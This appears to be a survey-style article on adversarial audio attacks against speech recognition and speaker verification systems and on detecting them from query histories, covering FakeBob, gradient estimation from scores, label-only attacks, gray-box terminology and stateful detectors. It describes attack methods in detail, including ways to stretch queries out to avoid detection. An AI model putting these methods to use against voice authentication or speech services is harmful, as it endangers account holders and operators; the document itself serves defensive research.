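# Detecting Adversarial Speech While It Is Being Generated, Under Gray-Box Access

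## How adversarial speech is made, one query at a time

Adversarial speech is audio deliberately altered to make a speech system give a wrong output, usually with little change that a listener would notice. The perturbation is the signal the attacker adds to the original recording. An attacker who has a copy of the system can work out the perturbation in private, but one who doesn't must often build it by trial and error, repeatedly sending the system a version of the audio, reading the answer, and changing the audio slightly. Each input and its answer make up one query, and a single attack can take thousands.

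Those queries arrive at machines that the system's operator controls, so the operator has a chance to detect the attack during generation, that is, before it has produced anything that works. The case of most interest is gray-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge of the target. Typically the attacker sees the scores that the system returns, such as a confidence or similarity value, but not its weights. The way an attack works determines what its trial queries look like, and therefore what a detector could look for.

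### Two kinds of target

Speech recognition turns audio into text and is used in dictation, automatic subtitles and voice assistants. DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser in Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), takes in 16,000 audio samples per second, divides them into 50 frames per second, and computes a probability for every letter at each frame. A decoding step then picks the phrase that best fits those probabilities.

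Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to a particular enrolled person, and phones, apps and financial services use it for login. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes the usual system, in which a neural network turns an enrolment recording and a test recording into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the voices. The system then computes a score, which is the similarity between the two embeddings, and compares it with a threshold. Whether the attacker can see this score matters a great deal.

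A speech recogniser is designed to discard the speaker's identity and keep the words, and a speaker verifier is designed to do the reverse, so an attack tuned to one may have no effect on the other.

Attacks also differ in their goal: an untargeted attack needs only some wrong output, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as the transcript of a chosen command. This difference is large in speech recognition, where Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting because making a system misspell a word does little for an attacker. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) later attempts an untargeted attack on a larger scale, trying to increase the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong. It sends the target no queries while building the audio. For speaker verification, *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) treats targeted and untargeted attacks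 as the same, because a verifier has a single enrolled speaker and can therefore make only one kind of false acceptance.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original recording, $d$ for the perturbation, $f$ for the system and $t$ for the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a $d$ such that

$$f(x+d)=t \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i |d_i|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $d_i$ is the change to the $i$-th audio sample and $\epsilon$ is a cap that keeps the change quiet. In this form the problem is hard to search. The output either equals $t$ or it doesn't, and a failed attempt gives no hint of how near it came. Attackers therefore put a loss $L(x+d)$ in its place, a number that shrinks as the output approaches $t$, and try to make that number small.

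Carlini and Wagner did so under the most generous assumption, white-box access, in which the attacker knows the model and all its weights. They built the loss from the probability that DeepSpeech gave to the target phrase, and minimised

$$\|d\|^2 + c\cdot L(x+d),$$

where the constant $c$ sets how much success matters relative to quietness. Whenever they found a solution they lowered the permitted loudness and went on, until no solution remained. With the weights in hand, ordinary calculus yields the gradient of the loss: for every audio sample, the direction in which it should move and how much the move would help.

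They took 100 clips from a public speech collection and aimed each at ten wrong phrases. Every attempt succeeded. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Producing one adversarial clip took up to 5,000 rounds of adjustment and about an hour on a single graphics card.

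The attackers did all of this on their own computer, so a company running the same model as a public service would have received nothing until the finished audio arrived. The 2018 attack also fed its files directly into the recogniser instead of playing them through a loudspeaker. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) plays its attack audio through a portable speaker, records it with a laptop microphone, and counts an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly. But this attacker also has the whole model, so a service would receive no queries it could use to detect the attack during generation.

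### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see a model's scores but not its weights can still compute a loss for any audio by submitting it, but cannot directly calculate how to change the audio to lower that loss. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which deals with image classifiers, describes the two usual ways around this. One is random search, which tries a change and keeps it only if the loss falls. The other is to estimate the gradient from the scores. Speech attacks have used both. Chen and colleagues compared a gradient estimator with particle swarm optimisation, a search that moves a whole population of candidates at once, on a speaker identification system, and the estimator clearly performed better.

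The obvious estimator changes one audio sample at a time and measures how the loss changes, but this takes too many queries to be practical. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems* that three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 samples, so one round of estimation requires at least 48,000 queries, and an attack needs many rounds.

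It is much cheaper to nudge all the samples at once, in a random direction. The attacker adds faint noise to the current audio and sends the result. If the loss went down, that particular noise pointed partly the right way; if it went up, the opposite noise did. One such test says very little, but an average over several gives a usable direction:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(x'+\sigma u_j)\,u_j .$$

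Here $x'$ is the current version of the audio, each $u_j$ is a random noise signal as long as the recording, $\sigma$ sets the noise level, and $m$ is the number of noisy copies. This method is called natural evolution strategies (NES).

Why this works is easier to see with a refinement that Chen and colleagues use. They draw the noises in opposite pairs, so that for every $u$ there is also a $-u$. The two terms of a pair then combine into

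$$\big[L(x'+\sigma u)-L(x'-\sigma u)\big]\,u ,$$

which is the direction $u$ weighted by how much the loss differs between its two ends. A direction that makes no difference contributes nothing. For faint noise the bracket is close to $2\sigma$ times the slope of the loss along $u$, and the average over many random directions approaches the true gradient.

Chen and colleagues use only 50 copies, or 25 pairs, for recordings with tens of thousands of samples. The estimate is very rough because it combines only 25 random directions in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. The attack still works because a rough estimate is enough. It uses only the sign of each entry to move every audio sample up or down by a small fixed amount, clips any sample that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, and repeats the process with 50 new copies of the updated recording.

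The operator receives a distinctive pattern of traffic, in which clusters of almost identical recordings arrive one after another, each slightly shifted from the last. These trial versions are intermediate audio, which the attacker sends before the attack has reached its goal.

### FakeBob and the acceptance threshold

The attack that Chen and colleagues built on this estimator is FakeBob, and it remains the reference point for score-based attacks on speaker verification. Its loss for a verifier is

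$$L(x)=\max\{\theta-S(x),\,-\kappa\},$$

where $S(x)$ is the score for the enrolled speaker, $\theta$ the acceptance threshold, and $\kappa$ a safety margin that the attacker chooses. The loss falls as the score climbs, and goes flat once the score has passed the threshold by the margin.

The attacker doesn't know the threshold $\theta$, so they can't tell from a score alone whether the verifier will accept their audio. An image classifier returns the class with the highest score, so an attacker can see when the wanted class is in front. A verifier can reject audio even when it scores higher than all the attacker's earlier attempts. In the formula, $\theta$ is a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction of the gradient, but it determines how far the attack must go. If the attacker guesses $\theta$ too low and adds no margin, the loss goes flat while the system is still rejecting the audio,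 and the attack stalls. If the guess is too high, the attack uses extra queries to reach a higher score than it needed.

FakeBob therefore estimates the threshold first. It starts with the score of a rejected recording, sets a somewhat higher target, and alters the audio until its score reaches that target. It keeps raising the target in this way until the system accepts the audio, and uses the score at acceptance as the estimate. On two open-source systems, it estimated 1.47 for a true threshold of 1.45 and 0.0936 for a true threshold of 0.091. The search took about three to thirteen minutes. It also consists of queries with slightly altered audio, so an operator would see it before the main attack begins.

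Chen and colleagues ran FakeBob against two older statistical verifiers, one GMM and one i-vector. It succeeded in 99% of attempts on each. At 50 queries a round, attacks took an average of 39 rounds (about 1,950 queries) on the GMM system and 84 rounds (about 4,200 queries) on the i-vector system. Attacks on the latter took 31 rounds (1,550 queries) when the source and target speakers were of the same gender and 135 rounds (6,750 queries) when they were not. Against Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service that returned scores, FakeBob succeeded every time, within 2,500 queries on average.

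When an attacker submits the audio directly as a file, for example through a service's programming interface, the perturbation is quiet. On the two open-source verifiers, it carried less than a thousandth of the recording's power. In a listening study, participants judged adversarial and reference recordings to come from the same speaker 54.6% of the time, against 53.7% for pairs of ordinary recordings. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker requires a much stronger perturbation, and 84.8% of participants heard noise in that case.

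*A fast gray-box adversarial example generation algorithm based on FakeBob* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries by reusing gradient estimates. FakeBob estimates a new gradient at every step, even when the old one would still work. The faster version, F-FakeBob, keeps moving in the same direction until the gain in score drops below a set value, and only then estimates again. Against verifiers built on ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet, two recent neural networks, it reached a targeted success rate of 99.2% with an average of 25.71% fewer queries than FakeBob. The attacker still sends about three quarters as many queries, and they still include clusters of noised copies, though less often.

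Scores also help against speech recognition, but the task is harder because the attacker has to change a whole phrase rather than a single number. Wang and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech using its output probabilities. They noticed that most audio samples hardly matter, since only about 5% had a gradient at least 80% as large as the maximum. Their attack searches for those samples and concentrates on them. It succeeded in 98% of cases on one speech collection and 99% on another, and needed 27% fewer queries than the best earlier methods. Still, they had to allow up to 300,000 queries per recording in their comparison, and two of the older methods usually failed even with that many.

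### When only the label or the transcript comes back

Many commercial recognisers return a transcript and nothing else. The loss is then out of reach, and the attacker has to turn the problem around. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_d\;\begin{cases}\|d\| & \text{if } f(x+d)=t,\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack starts from audio that already produces the transcript the attacker wants, typically a recording in which the target command is plainly audible. It then makes the command less and less noticeable while checking that the transcript stays the same. Unlike a score-based attack, which starts from innocent audio and works towards the target transcript, this attack already gets that transcript from much of its intermediate audio.

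The attacker can still estimate the gradient, but more crudely. The attacker now learns only whether each noised copy produces the target transcript, not how close it came. To form the estimate, the attacker adds the noise from copies that succeed and subtracts the noise from those that fail.

A further obstacle for speech attacks is that the service may return no transcript, whereas an image classifier always returns some class, even for a blend of a cat and a dog. When Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed the spoken words "stop" and "backward", Google's speech service returned nothing, which gave no indication of how to change the audio. Their attack, *PhantomSound*, therefore works in small steps. It adds brief fragments of speech sound to a recorded command, keeps those that bring the transcript closer to the target, and then makes the result quieter using gradient estimation. It also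 saves queries by reusing each gradient until it stops working, as F-FakeBob later did using scores.

PhantomSound needed about 300 queries for an untargeted attack on four commercial services, from 215 on Amazon's to 345 on Google's. Targeted attacks took about 1,500 queries and succeeded in 68% of cases. On Google's and IBM's services, for example, it could not turn "call mom" into "call 911".

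*Gradient Confusion* calls score-based attacks on image classifiers generally stronger than label-only ones, which seems natural because each answer contains much more information. On speech the advantage can be small. Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on two versions of DeepSpeech with the same ten commands. PhantomSound, which uses only transcripts, took 185 queries on one version and 226 on the other, while a score-based attack took 206 and 197. Ten commands is a small sample, and untargeted attacks are the easier kind, but hiding the scores evidently does not by itself make an attack impractical.

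TAINT, the attack in Liu, Yu and colleagues' *When Evil Calls*, also uses only transcripts, and works through an internet call. The attacker hides a command inside a sound such as a siren or a passing aeroplane and plays it into a video meeting. Compression and noise suppression in the calling software distort the audio, so the answers the attacker gets are noisy. To compensate, TAINT smooths its gradient estimates over successive rounds and sends more copies per round as it approaches the point where the transcript would change. With at most 1,500 queries per recording, it succeeded ten times out of ten on each of four commercial recognisers, through each of five calling programs. Liu and colleagues mention that repeated queries with similar audio in a short time can set off a provider's intrusion detection.

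Success rates for label-only attacks can mislead, because changing the label is easier than producing a valid adversarial recording. *MixedTruth* (2026) tests a label-only attack on a different kind of system, a detector of synthetic speech and synthetic background sound. With 100 queries, the attack obtained the wanted label for nearly every input, but only 0.13% of the resulting recordings met all the conditions for a valid attack, such as keeping the words and the speaker's identity intact. With 5,000 queries, 9.75% met them, so most of the queries went toward meeting those conditions rather than changing the label.

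### How many queries an attack takes

The published query counts run from a few dozen to several hundred thousand, but they are not all comparable. Surveys sometimes list about 1,000 "queries" for white-box attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, but the attacker runs these on their own copy of the model, so no operator receives them. Papers also report different counts for the same attack. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) gives about 10,000 queries for Occam, an earlier transcript-only attack on commercial recognisers, while *PhantomSound* and *When Evil Calls* both give about 30,000. For FakeBob, *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives at least 10,000 queries per attack on a verifier, several times the averages that Chen and colleagues measured. The count depends on the target model, the pair of voices and how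 quiet the result has to be, so it is safer to say that FakeBob needs thousands of queries than to rely on any one figure.

| Attack | Target | Attacker sees | Queries per attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob (Chen and colleagues) | Speaker verification, GMM | Scores | about 1,950 | 99% |
| FakeBob (Chen and colleagues) | Speaker verification, i-vector | Scores | about 4,200 | 99% |
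| FakeBob (Chen and colleagues) | Speaker verification, Talentedsoft | Scores | within 2,500 on average | 100% |
| F-FakeBob (Zheng and colleagues) | Speaker recognition, ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet | Scores | 25.71% fewer than FakeBob | 99.2% |
| Monte Carlo gradient sign attack (Wang and colleagues) | Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | Scores | limit of 300,000 | 98–99% |
| PhantomSound, targeted (Guo and colleagues) | Speech recognition, four commercial services | Transcript | about 1,500 | 68% |
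| TAINT (Liu and colleagues) | Speech recognition, four commercial services over calls | Transcript | at most 1,500 | 10 of 10 |

The number of queries per attack is falling. Liu and colleagues put the cost of an older attack with 300,000 queries at up to 1,200 US dollars on Google's service, so attackers have had a reason to use fewer queries even without any detector. Ge, Chen and colleagues describe VoxCloak, a targeted attack on speaker recognition that sends only a few hundred.

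The attacks that need the fewest queries create new audio instead of perturbing a recording. Cheng and colleagues' ALIF needs 35 queries on average against commercial recognisers, but its audio is a stuttering sound that people cannot understand, whereas a classic attack produces what seems to be an unaltered recording. Hwang and colleagues synthesise a new voice. One version of their method raises the score step by step, as FakeBob does, but adjusts the inputs of a speech synthesiser instead of the audio samples, and needs about 500 queries. The other sends 50 recordings, uses the 50 scores to estimate the enrolled person's embedding, and generates speech to match, with success rates of up to 91.65%. Those 50 recordings are deliberately unlike one another, so they lack the repetition that marks a FakeBob run.

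Suppose an attacker runs the classic score-based attack on a three-second recording, sends 50 noised copies at each step, and needs 200 steps. That makes 10,000 queries, or more than eight hours of audio, all of it versions of the same three seconds. If the score has to climb from 0.20 to a threshold of 0.60, it rises by an average of 0.002 per step, which is far too little to stand out in any single answer.

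The recording changes very little during the attack. Chen and colleagues measured audio on a scale from −1 to 1 and allowed no sample to differ from the original by more than 0.002. The working versions from any two steps therefore differ by at most 0.004 at any point, apart from the faint noise added to each copy. If the attacker cut queries by as much as F-FakeBob does on average, about 7,400 of the 10,000 would remain.

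The attacker also doesn't need to send the queries quickly. Chen and colleagues point out that they can pause between queries to avoid burdening the server. At one query a minute, the 10,000 queries would take just under a week.

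## What "gray-box" assumes about the attacker

Researchers disagree about whether to call FakeBob a black-box or a gray-box attack. Chen and colleagues, who built it, call it black-box because the attacker sees only the verifier's decisions and scores. Zheng and colleagues, who made it faster, call the same kind of attack gray-box. The disagreement matters little here because the attacker has to send the operator a great many queries either way. But some papers use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the complete model and never needs to contact the operator. An operator watching for suspicious queries could not detect that attack until it was finished.

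### White-box, black-box and the range between them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tried to standardise the vocabulary. In its taxonomy (NIST, 2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and may also know its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box covers everything in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. NIST classes an attacker who submits queries and reads back labels or confidences as black-box, and Chen and colleagues also call FakeBob a black-box attack.

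*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, makes the same idea more exact. It writes the attacker's knowledge as

$$\theta=(\mathcal D,\;\mathcal X,\;f,\;w),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $\mathcal X$ the set of features the system uses, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained weights. A white-box attacker has all four. The typical gray-box attacker has

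$$\theta=(\hat{\mathcal D},\;\mathcal X,\;f,\;\hat w),$$

where a hat marks something that the attacker has to approximate. They collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, and attack the surrogate. A black-box attacker has a hat on every entry. Even that attacker is not wholly ignorant, since anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that its makers trained it on animal pictures.

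This notation doesn't record what the system returns, how many queries the attack needs, or whether the attacker knows about a defence. Although these details matter little to someone studying a model's robustness, they are most of what an operator needs to know to catch an attack in progress.

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, comes closer to what the operator needs. It divides a speech system into its task, preprocessing, feature extraction, inference and decoding. A white-box attacker knows all five parts, and a black-box attacker knows only the task, for example that the system transcribes English. A gray-box attacker knows some of the parts, and the survey's table of what each attacker knows has a question mark for every gray-box entry. The survey's example is Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition, whose feature extraction was public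 while the rest of the pipeline was not. The survey also adds a "no-box" attacker, who doesn't even know the task, such as a caller who knows only that somebody may be recording and transcribing the call.

Abdullah and colleagues treat the number of queries and the type of output separately, and point out that too many queries will alert the defender. Under their scheme, seeing scores does not make an attacker gray-box, because scores are a type of output rather than knowledge of a component.

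### Incompatible uses of one word

Guo and colleagues draw the same line in *PhantomSound*. In their gray-box setting, the attacker cannot see the model's architecture or weights but receives a score for every possible output. These scores may be confidences or logits (the raw numbers a network produces before converting them to probabilities). The attacker estimates a gradient from them, as FakeBob does, and the paper's comparison of attacks lists FakeBob as gray-box. They reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only the final label.

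Speaker recognition papers don't use these terms consistently either. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also reserves "black-box" for attackers who see only accept or reject, and describes this setting as the closest to production systems designed to reveal little information. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only input-output pairs. Under this second definition, FakeBob is again a black-box attack if the output includes a score, as it does on some services.

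Research on defences uses "gray-box" to describe a very different attacker. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) protects image classifiers by rebuilding each input from the features that the classifier extracted and checking whether the copy resembles the original. Its gray-box attacker knows the unprotected classifier, including its weights, but does not know that the defence is in place, while its white-box attacker also knows about the defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) traces this usage to Meng and Chen, who had earlier proposed a similar defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same definition and notes that researchers use it mainly to evaluate defences.

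The gray-box setting isolates what the defence adds, because the attack would certainly succeed without it. But the setting also gives the defender an advantage that may not last. *Wild Patterns* recounts how two researchers tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They attributed this to the classifier's nonlinear form, but that explanation turned out to be wrong. As *Wild Patterns* argues, a system's resistance to generic attacks is no evidence that it would resist attacks designed specifically against it.

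"Gray-box" can also mean partial knowledge of the system itself. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that try to tell synthetic speech from real speech. Their gray-box attacker knows the detector's architecture but not its weights. They trained a network to alter synthetic speech until it fooled surrogate detectors, then tried the altered speech on other detectors. Knowing the architecture helped the attack considerably. Accuracy fell from 98% to 26% in the white-box test, from 92% to 54% in the gray-box test and from 94% to 84% in the black-box test.

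Farooq and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who relies only on queries, but the attack they tested learns from surrogate models in every condition. The target's operator would therefore receive no trial versions of the adversarial speech, even in the test called black-box.

The known part can also be training data or a component that anyone can download. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on classifiers that judge from a meme's picture and text together whether it is hateful. The attacks altered the pictures, and the paper counted how many of the classifiers' correct answers became wrong. An attacker with the full model could overturn 98% of them on the more exposed type of classifier. An attacker with only the training data overturned 44%, and one with only the public image-processing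 component overturned 45%. Technically skilled attackers with neither the data nor the component overturned 12–17%, and plain random noise overturned 5–8%. None of these picture attacks queried the target classifier.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "gray-box" for a backdoor attack on speech models, which happens before the model exists. The attacker adds altered recordings to the training data so that the finished model works normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a particular tone or a shift in pitch, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The gray-box attacker can only poison some of the training data, while the white-box attacker also controls the training process or the architecture. Any evidence of preparation is therefore in the training data, not in the query log.

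*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) treats "gray-box" as another name for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an input against one model and uses it on another.

The 2021 survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* sensibly recommends that every description of a gray-box attack state what the attacker knows and doesn't know about the model and its training data. For detection during generation, the description also has to cover queries and the detector.

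| Use of the label | What the attacker knows | What the system returns | Must the attacker query the operator? | Does the attacker know of the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (NIST) | The whole system | Nothing needed | No | Possibly |
| Gray-box, scores visible (Guo and colleagues, *PhantomSound*) | Neither architecture nor weights | Scores | Yes | Not specified |
| Gray-box, defence unknown (Liu, Yi and colleagues, *DAFAR*) | The whole unprotected model | Nothing needed | No | No |
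| Gray-box, architecture known (Farooq and colleagues) | Architecture, not weights | Nothing needed | No | Not specified |
| Gray-box, data or component known (Evtimov and colleagues) | Training data, or one public component | Nothing needed | No | Not specified |
| Gray-box, features and algorithm known (*Wild Patterns*) | Features and type of algorithm | Labels, if the attacker asks for them | Optional | Not specified |
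| Gray-box, poisoning (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *STEP*) | Some of the training data, which they can alter | Nothing needed | No | Not specified |
| Black-box, label only (Guo and colleagues, *PhantomSound*) | Neither architecture nor weights | A label or transcript | Yes, unless audio built on another model works | Not specified |

### Only queries give the attacker away

An operator can detect an attack during generation only if the attacker's trial versions reach the operator's machines. The attacker in *DAFAR* has the model's weights and can therefore work in private until the attack succeeds, as Carlini and Wagner could. A defence against this attacker has to work on the finished input.

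A reader therefore can't tell from the label "gray-box" or "black-box" whether early detection is possible. A black-box attacker who sees only transcripts may have to send more than a thousand similar recordings, which makes them far more visible than many of the gray-box attackers in the table. Among the gray-box settings, an operator has the most to gain from watching queries when the attacker can see the model's scores but not its weights, because the scores are useful to the attacker and available only from the operator.

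The distinction also affects how to read experiments on detectors. *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for speech recognition that compares each new query with earlier ones, and tests it on four attacks. Three are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the recogniser's weights. The experiment counted every step of those attacks as a query, although in practice none of them would reach the operator. The fourth, Devil's Whisper, targets commercial services that the attacker cannot run locally. The three white-box tests show whether the detector recognises the kind of gradual change an attack produces, but they don't show that it would catch those attackers.

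Whether the attacker knows about the detector is separate from whether they know about the model. Someone running FakeBob might know nothing about a verifier's weights and still reasonably suspect that the company monitors its traffic. Guo, Sun and colleagues say that their main results hold for a "zero-knowledge" attacker, meaning one unaware of the defence, and they test attackers who know about it separately. *Wild Patterns* uses the same term for an attacker who knows nothing about the model.

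### Cases that fit the definitions badly

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight recogniser (one whose weights are public), fine-tunes it on its customers' calls, and sells it as a service that returns transcripts. An attacker can download the same recogniser and learn its architecture and original weights $w_0$, but the service runs on $w_0+\Delta$, and only the company knows $\Delta$. This attacker is gray-box under Farooq and colleagues' definition, which covers attackers who know the architecture but not the current weights. The same attacker is black-box under *PhantomSound*'s definition, which covers attackers who get only transcripts. *DAFAR* also uses the term "gray-box", but for an attacker who has the exact model under attack, which this one does not.

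The operator needs to know whether audio built against $w_0$ also fools $w_0+\Delta$. If it does, the attacker can prepare everything offline. Evtimov and colleagues found a version of this problem in their meme classifiers. Some classifiers used a public image component unchanged, and an attacker with only that component could do serious damage. Retraining the component helped only against attackers who lacked the training data, since those who had it could do about as much damage.

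A company that has fine-tuned a public speech recogniser shouldn't count on the attacker having to query it, because researchers have built attacks on speech recognisers that send the target no queries. Some older evidence suggests stronger protection. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that audio built by gradient-based attacks almost never transferred between two speech systems, even when they had trained both with the same architecture, data split, settings and initial random seed. But a fine-tuned recogniser is probably more similar to the public model than two separately trained models are to each other, because it starts from the public model's weights.

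A service that rounds its scores causes a different difficulty. FakeBob learns from the difference between the scores of two noised copies. If the service rounds to steps of $q$, that difference becomes

$$R_q\big(S(x'+\sigma u)\big)-R_q\big(S(x'-\sigma u)\big),$$

where $R_q$ is the rounding. The result is zero unless a rounding boundary lies between the two scores. Suppose the current score is 0.434, the 50 copies score between 0.4335 and 0.4345, and the service gives two decimals. All 50 answers are then 0.43, every pair cancels, and the attacker has spent 50 queries to learn nothing about which way to go. At a current score of 0.435, some copies come back as 0.43 and others as 0.44, and the estimate works again, if crudely.

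Scores rounded to two decimals behave like a row of labels with a boundary every hundredth. An attacker can use louder noise to push the copies across a boundary, or borrow methods from label-only attacks. Coarser rounding leaves fewer boundaries, and a score between 0 and 1 rounded to a whole number is just accept or reject. The two-decimal service still literally meets *PhantomSound*'s definition of gray-box, but there is no natural point at which coarser rounding makes a service black-box. Where that line is drawn matters little to the operator, because the attacker still has to query, and rounding will, if anything, make them query more.

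Access can also differ between services from the same company. Chen and colleagues list iFlytek among the speaker recognition providers that return scores, while *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) names iFlytek's speech-to-text service as one that returns only a transcript. The latter paper argues that providers can easily hide scores, since ordinary customers may have no use for them. Abdullah and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which the attacker sees the final label and a few runners-up. This attacker presumably gets no measure of progress until the wanted answer appears on the list.

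Detection is hardest when the attacker has a good local copy of the system and queries the real one only to check the result. This attacker knows nearly as much as a white-box attacker. Their queries give the operator a chance to observe them, but not much of one. If the first recording they send works, the operator never sees any intermediate audio and is left with post-hoc detection of a single finished file.

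An operator has little chance of detecting an attack prepared on another system, because the attacker may need only a few queries to the target. When a speaker recognition system hid its scores, Chen and colleagues generated adversarial audio using another system and tried it on the target. Between 34% and 68% of attempts succeeded, except on Microsoft Azure's speaker verification, where the success rate was lower. As a rough estimate, if attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, an attacker would need $1/p$ queries on average, or about 1.5 at 68% and 2.9 at 34%. FakeBob needs thousands when it works from scores. The attempts could also start from different recordings, so the operator might see only two or three unrelated files that each sound like ordinary speech.

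An attacker can also use a local model to get more out of the target's scores. Hwang and colleagues adapted an idea from face recognition, where earlier researchers had attacked commercial systems with only 100 similarity scores. The queries were non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker fixed them all in advance. The attacker then transferred the scores to a local model and worked backwards to a face. For voices, as described earlier, 50 deliberately dissimilar recordings were enough. This attack is gray-box in the sense that favours detection, because the attacker sees scores but not weights and must query the operator. The operator can observe those queries but may not recognise them as an attack.

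### The defender has an access level too

Papers also apply these terms to defenders, whose access may differ from the attacker's. Wang, Chen and colleagues classify defences against speech backdoors by what the defender has. A white-box defender has the model and its training data, a gray-box defender has the model's internals but not the data, and a black-box defender has only the model's outputs. Their own defender is an outside auditor who can submit audio and read one label. To judge a recording, the auditor submits versions altered in various ways and checks how readily the label changes.

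The operator of a speech service is in a far better position than that auditor. It can inspect its own model and record exact scores, even if customers receive rounded scores or none. An attacker may therefore have only black-box access while the defender has full access. The operator can hide scores from the public and still see the score climb slowly towards the threshold.

The operator also has a record of all users' past queries, which none of these three categories covers. A detector can use this record without access to the model, or use the model without the record. *DAFAR* uses the classifier's internal features and checks each input separately, so it needs no query history. The detector of Guo, Sun and colleagues uses only the incoming audio and a memory of past queries, with no access to the recogniser's internals, so an operator could place it in front of almost any speech system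 without retraining anything.

The company that keeps this record may not be the target of the attack. In *PhantomSound*, an attacker targeting a Google Home speaker sends trial audio to Google's public speech-to-text service, and the victim's speaker receives only the finished sound. The trial queries come from the attacker's own account, and nothing connects them to the household. Google could in principle notice these queries, but the speaker's owner could not, even by monitoring the device closely.

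## Detection during generation compared with detection of finished audio

Post-hoc detection examines a single finished recording and decides whether someone has altered it to fool the system. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested this kind of detector on attacks against a recogniser of short spoken commands. Of the recordings the detector flagged, 93.5% were adversarial, and it found 91.2% of the adversarial ones. *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019) also treats the task as sorting recordings into two classes. Neither approach has to consider time, because the attack is over before the detector starts.

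Detection during generation uses a history of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this approach for image classifiers, arguing that a sequence of queries may reveal an attack even when no single input does. Guo, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to speech recognition.

### What counts as detecting an attack early

Let $x_t$ be the $t$-th query and $y_t$ the answer to it. A detector $D$ that judges the history raises its first alarm at

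$$\tau=\min\{t : D(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_t,y_t)=1\},$$

and the attack first succeeds at

$$T=\min\{t : x_t \text{ is working adversarial audio}\}.$$

Detection during generation succeeds if $\tau<T$. A post-hoc detector uses only $x_t$, so it does not need the earlier queries, and the operator can delete them.

Keeping a history takes up storage and reduces privacy. At two bytes per sample, a three-second recording is 96,000 bytes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner store 256 numbers per image, or 512 bytes, instead of the image itself. They calculate that a user who sent Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill about 5.5 gigabytes. A speech service could store similar summaries if they preserve what the detector needs to compare.

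An operator can also examine the logged queries after an attack has succeeded. *SEA* (2023) does this kind of forensic analysis to attribute attacks. The analysis uses the same evidence as early detection, but happens too late to prevent the attack.

### Time to detection

A detection rate is incomplete without the time of the first alarm. Guo, Sun and colleagues define their rate as

$$\frac{75\times\text{number of alarms}}{\text{number of queries}},$$

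because their detector normally makes one check per 75 queries. This is roughly the share of 75-query windows that it flags, and its meaning depends on how long the attack lasts. For Devil's Whisper, an attack of about 150 queries, the rate was 84.74%. There are only two windows, and the second closes as the attack ends. If the detector flags each window independently with that probability, it misses the first one, and so the chance to act in time, in about 15% of attacks. For another attack, of about 5,000 steps, the rate was almost the same at 84%, but there the chance of missing the first three windows is only 0.4%, and 225 steps is still very early.

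They also report that, at the first alarm, the original audio had about 112 times the perturbation's amplitude in the 5,000-step attack, but only 2.3 times in an attack that hides commands in songs. The second recording was already very noisy when the detector flagged it. Loudness is a poor measure of how early in an attack the alarm came, though, since some attacks start loud and become quieter.

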